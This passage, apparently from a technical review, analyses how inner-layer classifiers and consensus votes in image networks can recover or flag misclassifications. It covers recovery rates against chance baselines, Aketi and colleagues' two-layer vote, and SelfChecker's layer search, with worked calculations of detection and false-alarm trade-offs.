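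Across the 16 datasets, the recovery rate rose with this entropy (r = 0.87) and fell as the distance between layers' logits on shared errors grew (r = −0.77). A second measure of distance gave the same trend. Di Salvo and colleagues therefore attribute recovery to the layers' shared signal rather than to the kind of diversity found among separately trained networks.

The number of classes could explain both correlations more simply. With few classes, even a poor early layer is often right by chance, so all layers contribute and recovery is high. Wrong layers are also more likely to agree. On PCam, which has two classes, two layers that are both wrong must predict the same class, so their logits tend to be similar, whereas on ImageNet each can predict any of 999 wrong classes. Di Salvo and colleagues note that recovery is generally higher on datasets with fewer than 100 classes. Comparing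 datasets with the same number of classes would separate the explanations, but the largest such group among the 16 datasets is the four with ten classes.

### How much recovery is luck?

Suppose each of the eleven inner layers guessed at random among C classes. The probability that at least one of them would be right is

1 − (1 − 1/C)¹¹

With ten classes, this is 69%. Here is how it compares with the recovery rates for DINOv2:

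| Dataset | Classes | Last-layer errors | Recovery rate | Eleven random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCam | 2 | 4,202 | 69% | over 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 132 | 67% | 69% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 651 | 69% | 69% |
| MNIST | 10 | 268 | 76% | 69% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 3,519 | 43% | 23% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 948 | 44% | 10% |
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 659 | 37% | 5% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 10,971 | 18% | 1% |

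Recovery rates are highest on the datasets with ten classes, but random guesses would do about as well there. The 18% recovery rate on ImageNet is far above chance. The convolutional networks that Kaya and colleagues tested show the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, six random guesses would recover 47% of errors, close to the estimated recovery rate of 53%. On Tiny ImageNet, they would recover only 3%, while VGG-16's inner classifiers recovered 39%.

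Inner layers are not necessarily guessing when there are ten classes. They often repeat the last layer's mistake, so they have fewer independent chances to be right than random guesses would. Looking at one layer at a time reduces the effect of chance, because a single random guess among ten classes is right only 10% of the time. On CIFAR-10, layer 8 alone had the right answer for 41 of the 132 errors, or 31%. On MNIST, layer 9 had the right answer for 43% of the errors and layer 1 for only 3%.

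With two classes, even a single layer's recovery rate is uninformative, because any layer that disagrees with the last layer when it is wrong is right by definition. A classifier that always output the opposite of the last layer's answer would recover every error, but it would be wrong on every input the last layer gets right. On PCam, layer 1 recovered 1,794 of the 4,202 errors, more than any other layer, while layer 11 recovered 1,070. Layer 1 may have recovered more because it disagrees with the last layer more often, not because it contains better information about the tissue.

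Research on combining separate classifiers has a similar example. In *A DEEP analysis of the META-DES framework for dynamic selection* (2015), five linear classifiers were each right about half the time on a two-class problem, and the best reached 53.5%. At least one of the five was right on 99.5% of test inputs, compared with about 97% expected from five independent random guesses.

Random guessing among all classes may also be too low a baseline. A misclassified image often has two plausible labels, such as banana and ice cream. If each of six layers picked one of the two at random, at least one would output "banana" 98% of the time, whether the dataset had ten classes or a thousand. The low probabilities that Kaya and colleagues found for lost right answers would fit this explanation. Retraining the auxiliary classifiers from different random starting points would test it, because a layer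 with real information should recover the right answer for mostly the same images each time. Di Salvo and colleagues trained theirs three times, but they report average counts, which do not show whether the images were the same.

### Recovering an error requires choosing the right layer

A recovery rate counts an error as recoverable if any layer classifies the input correctly. To correct the error, a system would also have to identify which layer is right. *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity* (2023) points out that nobody can build an oracle that does this in practice, because it needs the true labels. The recovery rate is therefore an upper bound on the share of errors that a system could correct by choosing among the layers' answers.

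Real methods have stayed well below this bound. Wołczyk and colleagues passed each inner classifier's logits to the next one and combined the resulting predictions with learned weights. VGG-16 reached 73.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 71.5% for independent inner classifiers and what appears to be an oracle accuracy of 82.9%. Di Salvo and colleagues report these average accuracies over their 16 datasets:

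| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of the 12 layers | 65.3% |
| Best single layer | 89.5% |
| Learned weighting of the layers' logits | 89.7% |
| Larger classifier on the last layer only | 90.7% |
| Larger classifier on all layers' activations | 91.4% |
| Oracle | 93.7% |

The majority vote did badly because most of the early layers are poor classifiers and every layer had equal weight. Learned weights solved that problem but gained only 0.2 points over the best single layer. *Online local pool generation for dynamic classifier selection* (2018) reports a similar difficulty with separate classifiers, where methods that pick one classifier for each input can miss the right one even when the set is sure to contain it.

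The oracle accuracy is an upper bound only for methods that choose among the layers' existing answers. The larger classifier, which uses all layers' activations, produces a new answer, and it slightly exceeded the oracle accuracy on EuroSAT and a dataset of car photographs.

A larger classifier on the last layer alone accounted for 1.2 of the 1.9 points gained over the best single layer. On ImageNet, it reached 81.7%, close to the oracle's 82.0%. Much of the information that seemed lost before the last layer may therefore still be in that layer, in a form that the small classifier could not use. Odonnat and colleagues also found unused information in the last layer of vision models. Probing a different part of that layer, its feedforward activations, gave on average 42% of the improvement available from the best combination of layer and part. But inner layers did help on some datasets. On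 traffic signs, the larger classifier reached 75.0% with the last layer alone and 79.3% with all layers.

A lower recovery rate doesn't necessarily mean a better network. *Towards Anytime Classification* describes two changes to an image network that were meant to stop later outputs from losing right answers. Both narrowed the gap between oracle accuracy and final accuracy, but mostly by lowering oracle accuracy rather than raising final accuracy, because the inner outputs gave fewer right answers.

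### From recovery to detection

Flagging an error is easier than correcting it because flagging doesn't require the right answer. If the final answer for the banana picture is "ice cream" and an inner layer outputs "lemon", the disagreement reveals the error even though neither answer is right. For a detector that flags any disagreement, the detection rate is therefore at least as high as the recovery rate.

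The recovery rate covers only errors, but a detector's false-alarm rate depends on how often inner layers disagree with right answers. A layer can recover many errors while disagreeing with even more right answers. Suppose layer 1 were right on 75% of PCam's 32,768 images, or 24,576. It recovers 1,794 of the last layer's errors, so both layers would be right on the other 22,782. The last layer is right on 28,565 images, so layer 1 would disagree with 5,783 of its right answers. A detector that flagged every disagreement between the two layers would catch 43% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 20%, and only 24% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

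Di Salvo and colleagues do not report layer 1's accuracy, but they give the necessary counts for layer 11:

| Dataset | Last-layer errors that layer 11 gets right | Right last-layer answers that layer 11 gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PCam | 1,070 of 4,202 (25%) | 1,191 of 28,565 (4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 33 of 132 (25%) | 128 of 9,867 (1%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 203 of 948 (21%) | 807 of 9,052 (9%) |
| GTSRB | 851 of 3,519 (24%) | 1,332 of 9,111 (15%) |
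| ImageNet | 1,356 of 10,971 (12%) | 10,667 of 39,028 (27%) |

The right-hand column gives the exact false-alarm rate of a detector that flags disagreement between layers 11 and 12. The middle column also gives the detector's exact detection rate on PCam, because PCam has only two classes. There, layer 11 disagrees with wrong answers about six times as often as with right ones, and 47% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 13% of all answers. Disagreement is therefore a sign of error on PCam, although the detector misses three quarters of the errors.

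With more classes, layer 11 can also disagree with the last layer by giving a different wrong answer, so the detection rate is higher than the figure in the middle column by an unknown amount. On CIFAR-10, at least 20% of flagged answers are wrong, compared with 1.3% of all answers, so the signal is useful there too. On ImageNet, the false-alarm rate is 27%, but the detection rate is known only to be at least 12%. Using layer 11's answer whenever it disagreed with the last layer would fix 1,356 ImageNet errors and introduce 10,667 new ones.

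Early layers disagree with the last layer's right answers even more often. On EuroSAT, layer 1 was right and layer 2 wrong on 1,154 images, which Di Salvo and colleagues present as evidence that the layers complement each other. But layer 1 was right on only 101 of the images the last layer got wrong, so the last layer was already right on at least 1,053 of the 1,154.

The figures from Kaya and colleagues allow a similar estimate for VGG-16. Its earliest auxiliary classifier was right on 24% of the Tiny ImageNet images, made up of 21% where the final answer was also right and 3% where it was wrong. The final answer was right on 59% of the images, so the earliest classifier disagreed with a right final answer on 38%, or almost two thirds of the images the final answer got right. A detector that flagged every disagreement would raise false alarms on all of these, even before counting disagreements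 from the other five classifiers.

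## How does a vote among linear classifiers flag an error?

A detector that flags any disagreement among many layers wrongly flags most of the network's correct answers. Aketi and colleagues avoided this by comparing only two neighbouring inner layers, deep enough in the network to be fairly accurate. Their system gives no answer if the two layers predict different classes. Otherwise, it either gives the shared answer at once or runs the rest of the network to check it.

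### From stopping early to giving no answer

The design grew out of work on saving energy. Panda, Sengupta and Roy (2015), in *Conditional Deep Learning for Energy-Efficient and Enhanced Pattern Recognition*, attached linear classifiers to the early layers of a small network for handwritten digits. If exactly one class had enough confidence at a layer, their system output that class and skipped the remaining layers. Otherwise the next layer ran. They kept a classifier only if it saved more operations on images that stopped there than it added for images that went on. On MNIST, the system cut the average number of operations per image by a factor of 1.91 and raised accuracy from 97.5% to 98.9%.

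Such a system always answers, because an image that never reaches the confidence threshold gets the last layer's answer. Aketi and colleagues added a "no decision" output that depends on agreement between layers. They also changed the features the inner classifiers use.

### Choosing features for each class

The networks in these experiments are convolutional, so each layer slides many small filters across its input. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map. Some maps matter more for one class than for another. For example, a map that responds to curved yellow edges might help identify bananas but not trucks.

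To find the maps that matter for each class, Aketi and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The method starts with a class's score at the output and divides it among the activations that produced it, then repeats this layer by layer towards the input. If activation aᵢ feeds into neuron k with weight wᵢₖ, and neuron k has relevance Rₖ, then activation i receives the share

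Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

An activation's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from all the neurons it feeds into. Each neuron passes on exactly the relevance it received, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

Suppose the score for ice cream is 3, the sum of a contribution of 4 from one activation and −1 from another. Their relevances are then 4 and −1. Aketi and colleagues used a variant that divides αRₖ among the positive contributions and −βRₖ among the negative ones, where α − β = 1. They set α = 2 and β = 1, so the relevances become 6 and −3, which still add up to 3.

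The next step is to average these values by class. *Gradual Channel Pruning while Training using Feature Relevance Scores* (2020), which uses the result to decide which feature maps to remove from a network, describes the procedure. For each training image, it averages the relevance over all positions in a feature map and adds this number to the row for the image's true class. Dividing by the number of images in the class gives a matrix with one row per class and one column per feature map:

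M(j, i) = average relevance of map i over the training images of class j

In a ten-class network, a layer with 256 maps has a 10 × 256 matrix. For each class, Aketi and colleagues selected the k maps with the highest values in that class's row.

The relevance values may be less specific to a class than this suggests. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that several methods of this family, including the α = 2, β = 1 variant, largely ignore a network's later layers. Each backward step multiplies the relevances by a matrix of shares. If all the shares are non-negative, as they are when β = 0, a long product of such matrices turns almost any starting point into the same pattern, up to scale. With β = 0, the pixels marked as relevant to "Persian cat" in VGG-16 were almost the same as those for "King Charles spaniel" in the same picture. In experiments, Sixt and colleagues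 found that the pattern also converges with α = 2 and β = 1.

The matrix can still be useful, because row j covers only training images of class j. Pictures of bananas activate different maps from pictures of trucks, so the rows would differ even if the method ignored which class's score it started from. But in that case, choosing the maps with the highest average activation for each class might work as well. Comparing the two ways of choosing maps would show how much the relevance calculation contributes.

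### One yes-or-no classifier per class

Aketi and colleagues trained one linear classifier per class at each of the two inner layers of the frozen network. The banana classifier, for example, uses only the k maps selected for bananas to estimate whether the image shows a banana. Each layer's vote is the class whose classifier gives the highest score. This takes 20 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and 400 for Tiny ImageNet.

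An ordinary auxiliary classifier uses the same activations for every class. Here, each class uses only k selected maps, which keeps the classifiers small. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with k = 64, the classifiers added 0.08 million parameters to the network's 33.6 million. That is about 60 weights for each selected map, so the classifiers seem to use the values at individual positions in each map rather than the map's average.

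### The consensus rule

The system then combines the two votes as follows:

```
a = class with the strongest "yes" at the first inner layer
b = class with the strongest "yes" at the second inner layer

if a ≠ b:
    output "no decision" and stop
if the combined confidence of the two votes is at least 0.9:
    output a and stop

run the remaining layers to get the final answer c
if c = a:
    output c
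else:
    output "no decision"
```

If the first inner layer's vote on the banana picture is "banana" and the second's is "ice cream", the system outputs "no decision" without computing the final answer. To score the detector, researchers run the full network separately and check whether its answer is wrong.

If both votes are "ice cream" with a confidence of 0.95, the system outputs "ice cream" and the error goes unnoticed. If both are "banana" with a confidence of 0.6, the remaining layers run and produce "ice cream", and the system flags the picture because this differs from the votes. The inner layers were right in this case, but the rule doesn't determine whether the votes or the final output is correct.

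The confidence threshold therefore matters only when the inner layers agree, in which case it determines how often the last layer checks their answer.

### Results on ordinary errors

Aketi and colleagues tested the method on five combinations of dataset and network:

| Dataset and network | Inner layers | Network's error rate | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
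| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 7 and 8 | 7.88% | 43.98% | 6.10% | 9.09% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 12 and 13 | 5.76% | 44.37% | 5.76% | 8.07% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 9 and 10 | 25.62% | 46.40% | 7.70% | 17.67% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 31 and 32 | 24.56% | 51.04% | 11.19% | 20.98% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 15 and 16 | 43.15% | 61.85% | 27.39% | 42.26% |

In all five, the system flagged wrong answers more often than right ones. Softmax confidence caught more errors at the same false-alarm rates on the CIFAR datasets, but it requires running the whole network. The vote also flagged between 38% and 70% of unfamiliar images.

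The reduction in computation depended on how early the two inner layers came in the network. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, about 89% of test images went no further than layer 8, which reduced the average number of operations by 33%. This implies that the computation up to layer 8 is about 63% of a full run. For ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, about 88% of images also stopped early, but the average number of operations fell by only 6% because the inner layers were close to the end.

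Stopping early slightly lowers accuracy. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the detection and false-alarm rates imply that for 86.50% of all inputs, the full network would have been right and the system would not have flagged the input. The system actually answered 86.43% correctly. The difference of about 7 images in 10,000 probably comes from confident early answers that the last layer would have contradicted.

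### What a flag tells the user

Most of the images the system flags are classified correctly, because the false-alarm rate applies to a much larger group than the detection rate does. VGG-16 misclassifies 788 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and gets 9,212 right. The system flags about 347 of the errors (43.98%) and 562 of the right answers (6.10%), so only 38% of the 909 flagged images are real errors.

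Accuracy rises from 92.1% on all images to 95.1% on the 91% that the system accepts. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have left accuracy at 92.1%. A perfect detector could have removed every error by rejecting only 7.88% of the images.

Odds make it easier to compare the five results. The odds of an error are the probability of an error divided by the probability of a right answer. A flag multiplies these odds by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate:

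odds of error after a flag = odds of error before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the odds before a flag are 0.0788/0.9212 = 0.086, and the ratio is 43.98/6.10 = 7.2. The odds after a flag are 0.62, which corresponds to a probability of 38%. The same calculation for each combination gives:

| Dataset and network | Detection rate / false-alarm rate | Flagged inputs that are errors | Accuracy on all inputs | Accuracy on accepted inputs |
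|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 7.2 | 38% | 92.1% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 7.7 | 32% | 94.2% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 6.0 | 67% | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 4.6 | 60% | 75.4% | 84.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 63% | 56.9% | 71.5% |

Tiny ImageNet has the highest detection rate of the five, but it is also where the vote is worst at separating wrong answers from right ones. Most flags are correct, but only because the network is wrong so often. The system rejects 42% of all images, including more than a quarter of those the network gets right, and 28.5% of the answers it accepts are still wrong. Aketi and colleagues suggest that a deeper network could do better.

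CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 is the opposite case. It has the best ratio, but two thirds of its flags are false alarms because the network makes few mistakes.

Better classifiers make this problem worse. Odonnat and colleagues report that a linear classifier on the last layer of DINOv2 classifies 99.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. If the vote kept VGG-16's detection and false-alarm rates at that accuracy, only 7% of flagged images would be errors. The system would reject 6.5% of all images to reduce the error rate from 1% to 0.6%. A better network might well have a lower false-alarm rate, since its inner layers may agree more often on easy images. But for half of the flags to be real errors at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall about fourteenfold, from 6.10% to 0.44%.

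The detector in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) estimates class probabilities from the activations of 13 layers of VGG-16 and 25 layers of a vision transformer. It then compares each image's pattern of probabilities across layers with the typical pattern for its predicted class. Unlike a plain vote, this method doesn't count disagreement against an image if that disagreement is normal for the class.

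Capelli and colleagues tested both networks on CIFAR-100 with a threshold that flagged 5% of correct answers. The detector caught 37% of VGG-16's errors and 45% of the transformer's. But a larger share of VGG-16's flags were real errors, about 69% compared with 58% for the transformer, because VGG-16 was wrong on 23% of images and the transformer on only 13%.

### Tuning the vote

Aketi and colleagues had three main settings to choose: the two layers, the number of feature maps per class and the confidence threshold.

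The researchers looked for pairs of layers with a false-alarm rate of 5% to 10% and a detection rate of 40% to 50%. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, layers 7 and 8 met this target. The four CIFAR results look so similar partly because they all had the same target.

Moving the pair towards the output reduced false alarms, but it also reduced error detection, because layers just before the output mostly match its decision, even when that decision is wrong.

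Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for this copying in *The Tunnel Effect*. They trained linear classifiers on every layer of several image networks and found that accuracy rose over the early layers and then levelled off. The remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, mainly compress the earlier layers' output, moving activations from images of the same class closer together and the classes further apart. An image whose activations are grouped with those of ice creams at the start of the tunnel will therefore tend to stay in that group.

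Masarczyk and colleagues place the start of the tunnel at the layer where a linear classifier first reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this was layer 7 in VGG-16 and layer 13 in ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, it was between layers 29 and 31 in ResNet-34, depending on the training run. On the same datasets, Aketi and colleagues had chosen layers 7 and 8 in VGG-16, 12 and 13 in ResNet-18, and 31 and 32 in ResNet-34, so their search seems to have found the start of the tunnel by trial and error. A classifier with 95% of the network's final accuracy must be wrong on at least 5% of the images that the network gets right, which is close to the false-alarm rates that Aketi and colleagues accepted.

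Choosing the number of maps per class, k, involves a tradeoff between detecting errors and avoiding false alarms. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, doubling k from 64 to 128 lowered the false-alarm rate from 6.2% to 4.6% and the detection rate by 5 percentage points. Aketi and colleagues considered the loss in detection too large and kept k at 64. In 10,000 images, using k = 64 instead of 128 would catch about 39 more errors but raise about 147 more false alarms. A user who can easily check flagged images might accept nearly four false alarms for each extra error caught, but a user who needs an answer for as many images as possible would prefer k = 128, with which about 42% of flags would be real errors instead of 38%.

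Changing the threshold gave a better trade-off. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increased the detection rate from 39.34% to 43.15%, while the false-alarm rate changed by only about 0.01 percentage points. In 10,000 images, that means about 30 more errors caught and roughly one more false alarm. The number of operations rose only from 0.66 to 0.67 of a full run. When the inner layers agree with moderate confidence, a check by the last layer therefore seems well worth the small increase in computation and false alarms.

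Aketi and colleagues report that detection became worse at thresholds above 0.9. This is hard to reconcile with the rule, because a higher threshold sends more images to the last layer for checking, which can add flags but never remove one. If the set of errors is fixed, the detection rate cannot fall. They may have counted errors in a way that depends on the threshold, for instance by using the system's own answers instead of the full network's.

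### Does the vote measure inconsistent representations?

Aketi and colleagues use these detection results to support their claim that misclassified examples lack consistent hidden representations. They infer the inconsistency from how often the vote fails and do not measure how an image's representation changes over the whole network.

The inference is reasonable as a statement about averages. On the CIFAR datasets, wrong answers failed the vote 4.6 to 7.7 times as often as right ones. But most errors passed the vote in three of the four CIFAR combinations, and almost half did in the fourth, so a typical misclassified CIFAR image is consistent by this measure.

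The detection rate also combines inputs flagged because the two inner layers disagree with inputs flagged because the last layer contradicts both. Only separate counts would show how much of the signal was already present at the inner layers.

Some of the disagreement must come from the small classifiers' limited access to the layer, rather than from the representations. Doubling k removed about a quarter of the false alarms and about a ninth of the detections without changing any activation in VGG-16. Training ordinary linear classifiers on all the activations of the same two layers would show how much disagreement remains.

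### Consensus rules in later work

Most later systems that take a vote among inner classifiers use it to decide when to stop, and still answer every input. *BERT Loses Patience* (2020) applies the idea to BERT, a language model, and stops once enough successive layers have given the same answer. The aim is to avoid stopping because of a single overconfident classifier. But successive classifiers can also agree on a wrong answer. In the earlier banana example, the second and third inner classifiers both output "lemon", so a system that stopped after two matching answers in a row would output "lemon".

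*Early Exiting with Ensemble Internal Classifiers* (2021) counts votes from all the layers so far, whether or not they are successive. At layer l, the score is

V = (votes for the most popular class) / lᵖ

where p is at least 0 and less than 1. The system stops when V reaches a threshold. With p = 0.5, three votes for ice cream among the first four layers give 3/2 = 1.5, and four votes give 2. Such a count could also serve as an error detector that flags inputs whose score is still low at the last layer. Unlike the two-layer vote, it would give a graded score.

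Gambella, Pittorino and colleagues (2026), in *SQUAD*, take the votes from separate networks instead. Their system runs three networks side by side, each with classifiers at several depths. At each depth, it looks for a class with at least two votes. It then computes a cautious estimate of the voters' confidence:

lower bound = mean confidence − t × (standard deviation / √number of voters)

The value of t comes from a standard statistical table and is 6.31 for two voters. If two networks vote for ice cream with confidences of 0.99 and 0.97, the mean is 0.98 but the lower bound is only 0.92. This is below the threshold of 0.95 that Gambella and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, so the system would continue to the next depth. At the last depth, it has to give an answer regardless of the votes.

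Mistakes made by separate networks can be more independent than those made by two neighbouring layers, because one layer takes its input directly from the other. But Gambella and colleagues warn that if all the networks make the same error at some depth, the vote will only reinforce it, and they expect this to happen more often at early depths. They therefore searched for network designs that disagree with each other. At the first depth, pairs of the resulting networks disagreed on 4% of CIFAR-10 images and 21% of CIFAR-100 images.

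Energy-saving error detection has also moved away from votes. In *QUTE*, Ghanathe and Wilton (2024) designed a detector for microcontrollers with as little as 256 kilobytes of storage. They found that simple classifiers on the inner layers of a small CIFAR-10 network were too weak, with accuracies of 60% and 71% compared with 84% at the output. Strengthening them added about 397,000 parameters, which made the network too large for the device.

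Ghanathe and Wilton used the inner classifiers only during training, repeatedly copying some of their weights into several small classifiers at the end of the network. They then removed the inner classifiers and averaged the probabilities from the remaining ones. The method added only about 8,200 parameters. On a mixture of ordinary and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the averaged confidence separated right from wrong answers with an ROC area of 0.86, compared with 0.84 for the unmodified network.

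## Which layers should be consulted?

Early layers often disagree with the final answer even when it is right, and the last few layers mostly agree with it even when it is wrong. A detector that counts votes from too many of these layers makes poor use of the information in the layers between them. For example, suppose a detector flags an input if at least half of a network's 16 inner layers contradict the final answer. If the first four layers always contradict the answer and the last eight always repeat it, only the middle four carry any information, and all four must contradict the answer before the detector flags the input. If the detector consulted only those four, two contradictions would be enough.

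Aketi and colleagues chose two neighbouring layers by trial and error. Xiao and colleagues automated the choice in a system called SelfChecker, which tries every combination of layers and picks a separate combination for each class.

### Densities instead of linear classifiers

SelfChecker does not use linear classifiers. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on the activations of each training image and averages the curves for each class. For a layer with a single activation, the density of class c at the value h is

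f_c(h) = (1 / ms) Σᵢ K((h − hᵢ) / s)

where h₁ to hₘ are the activations of the m training images of class c, K is the standard bell curve and s is its width. A small s gives a jagged density and a large s gives a flat one. For layers with many activations, the curves have many dimensions.

Suppose two training pictures of bananas have activations of 1 and 2, two of ice creams have activations of 3 and 5, and s is 1. For a new picture with an activation of 2.5, the density is 0.24 for bananas and 0.18 for ice creams, so the layer's answer is "banana".

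SelfChecker keeps the network frozen. To keep the number of dimensions manageable, it averages each feature map into one number and drops activations that barely vary.

### Searching for the best layers

The search requires labelled validation images, which played no part in training the network. SelfChecker groups them by the network's answer, so one group contains every image that the network called "ice cream". Within each group, it tries every possible subset of layers. A subset flags an image if at least half of its layers contradict the network's answer. SelfChecker keeps the subset with the highest F1 score:

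F1 = 2 × errors caught / (2 × errors caught + errors missed + false alarms)

If the "ice cream" group contains 60 errors, a subset that catches 30 of them with 20 false alarms scores 60/110 = 0.55. Another subset that catches 36 with 50 false alarms scores 72/146 = 0.49, so SelfChecker would select the first.

A network's L layers have 2ᴸ − 1 non-empty subsets, which is 255 for 8 layers, 65,535 for 16 and 1,048,575 for 20. After the search over these subsets, the network's prediction for a new image determines which layers are consulted.

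### The second check

Layers can contradict "ice cream" without agreeing on an alternative. SelfChecker therefore checks whether any other class is a better candidate than the network's answer. For each combination of network answer and candidate class, it uses the validation images to choose another set of layers, the ones that best recognise the candidate. The candidate's score is

score = (share of its layers that output the candidate) × (its weight)

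A candidate class gets a higher weight if it was often the true class when the network gave the same answer. For example, networks often misread a handwritten 1 as a 7 but rarely as a 2, so the candidate 1 has a higher weight when the answer is 7 than when it is 2.

Suppose the first vote flags the answer "ice cream". If 40% of the layers for ice cream output "ice cream" and ice cream's weight is 0.5, its score is 0.20. If 70% of the layers for banana output "banana" and banana's weight is 0.4, its score is 0.28. Banana scores higher, so SelfChecker keeps the flag and offers "banana" as a substitute answer. If only 40% of the layers for banana had output "banana", its score would have been 0.16 and SelfChecker would have withdrawn the flag. A similar check on images that passed the first vote can add flags.

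The second check removes many false alarms and loses few detections:

| Network and dataset | Detection rate, before and after | False-alarm rate, before and after | Flagged images that are errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, Fashion MNIST | 55.4%, 51.8% | 3.5%, 1.0% | 55%, 81% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 84.4%, 81.0% | 13.4%, 7.1% | 73%, 83% |
| VGG-16, Fashion MNIST | 50.7%, 46.9% | 3.5%, 0.9% | 49%, 78% |

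For ResNet-20 on Fashion MNIST, SelfChecker caught 26 fewer errors but raised 232 fewer false alarms.

### Results on ordinary errors

Xiao and colleagues tested the full system on ten combinations of dataset and network. On average, it caught 60.56% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 2.04%, but the results varied widely:

| Dataset and network | Network's error rate | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flagged images that are errors |
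|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvNet | 0.6% | 62.5% | 0.2% | 63% |
| MNIST, VGG-16 | 1.1% | 74.3% | 0.3% | 73% |
| Fashion MNIST, ConvNet | 7.9% | 41.6% | 0.5% | 87% |
| Fashion MNIST, VGG-16 | 6.3% | 46.9% | 0.9% | 78% |
| Fashion MNIST, ResNet-20 | 7.3% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 19.6% | 61.9% | 2.0% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 7.8% | 49.3% | 1.2% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 7.9% | 52.2% | 0.6% | 87% |
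| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 33.2% | 84.2% | 6.6% | 86% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 30.5% | 81.0% | 7.1% | 83% |

On VGG-16 networks with about the same CIFAR-10 error rate, 38% of the inputs flagged by Aketi and colleagues' two-layer vote were actually misclassified, compared with 78% for SelfChecker. But SelfChecker always needs the network's final answer, so it cannot save computation by stopping early.

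Xiao and colleagues also compared SelfChecker with ConfidNet, which trains a second network to estimate the probability that the first assigns to the true class, and Dissector, which uses classifiers on inner layers. ConfidNet caught 54.3% of errors on average with a false-alarm rate of 4.0%, and Dissector caught 60.1% with a false-alarm rate of 7.7%. SelfChecker beat ConfidNet on both rates in all ten combinations, and it beat Dissector on both in six. In the other four, Dissector caught more errors than SelfChecker but raised more false alarms.

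SelfChecker had an advantage in the comparison because it used the labelled validation images to choose its layers and weights. ConfidNet used those images only to set a threshold, and Dissector used them to set a threshold and choose one of three weighting schemes. Xiao and colleagues attribute ConfidNet's weaker results to its learning from training images, on which the network makes few mistakes. Training ConfidNet on the validation images as well would show how much of SelfChecker's lead comes from having more errors to learn from.

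Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, reran SelfChecker on the only network its developers had released, the ConvNet for CIFAR-10. SelfChecker caught 64.0% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 3.0%, close to the original 61.9% and 2.0%. This confirms the original result for this network but doesn't show that the method works on others. Preparing the detector took 32 minutes and about 40 gigabytes of memory for a network with only 2.9 million parameters.

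Pinconschi and colleagues also adapted SelfChecker to small networks for tabular data, such as bank records. The results were mixed, and they are hard to interpret because the reported error counts do not match. For example, they list 202 test-set errors for one network but 538 in their SelfChecker results for the same network.

### Did the search find better layers?

To test the search by itself, Xiao and colleagues turned off the second check and compared three ways of choosing layers for VGG-16 on Fashion MNIST. For each class, the random choice used the same number of layers as the search had selected.

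| Layers | Errors caught, out of 625 | Detection rate | False alarms, out of 9,375 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 209 | 33.4% | 230 | 2.5% |
| Random | 280 | 44.8% | 482 | 5.1% |
| Selected | 317 | 50.7% | 329 | 3.5% |

The selected layers were clearly better than the random ones, catching more errors with fewer false alarms. The comparison with all layers is less clear, because the selected layers caught more errors but also raised 99 more false alarms. Using all 16 layers and flagging an image when, say, six of them contradicted the answer would also have increased both the errors caught and the false alarms.

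A rough calculation suggests that the search still helped. Lowering a detector's threshold normally adds flags that are less reliable than the existing ones, so the ratio of detections to false alarms should fall. If it does, using all layers at the selected layers' false-alarm rate would catch at most 33.44 × 3.51/2.45 = 47.9% of errors. The selected layers caught 50.7%, about 18 errors more than that limit.

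The second check made a larger difference for this network. It removed about 250 of the 329 false alarms and lost only about 24 detections. SelfChecker's low false-alarm rates therefore come more from requiring a plausible alternative class than from the initial choice of layers.

Xiao and colleagues do not report which layers the search selected, so their results cannot show whether middle layers were the best choice.

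### Many combinations, few errors

For VGG-16, the search compares 65,535 subsets of layers using very few errors. The network misclassified 625 Fashion MNIST test images. If it made about as many errors on the 10,000 validation images, SelfChecker had roughly 60 errors per class with which to compare the subsets. On MNIST, it made only 113 test errors, or about 11 per class.

With so few errors, a subset can look good by luck. Suppose 100 independent detectors would each catch 45% of errors in the long run. On a sample of 60 errors, their measured rates would typically be off by about 6 percentage points, and the best of the 100 would appear to catch about 61%, but it would still catch only 45% of new errors. The problem is less severe for SelfChecker's 65,535 subsets than it would be for that many independent detectors, because subsets that share most of their layers flag mostly the same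 images.

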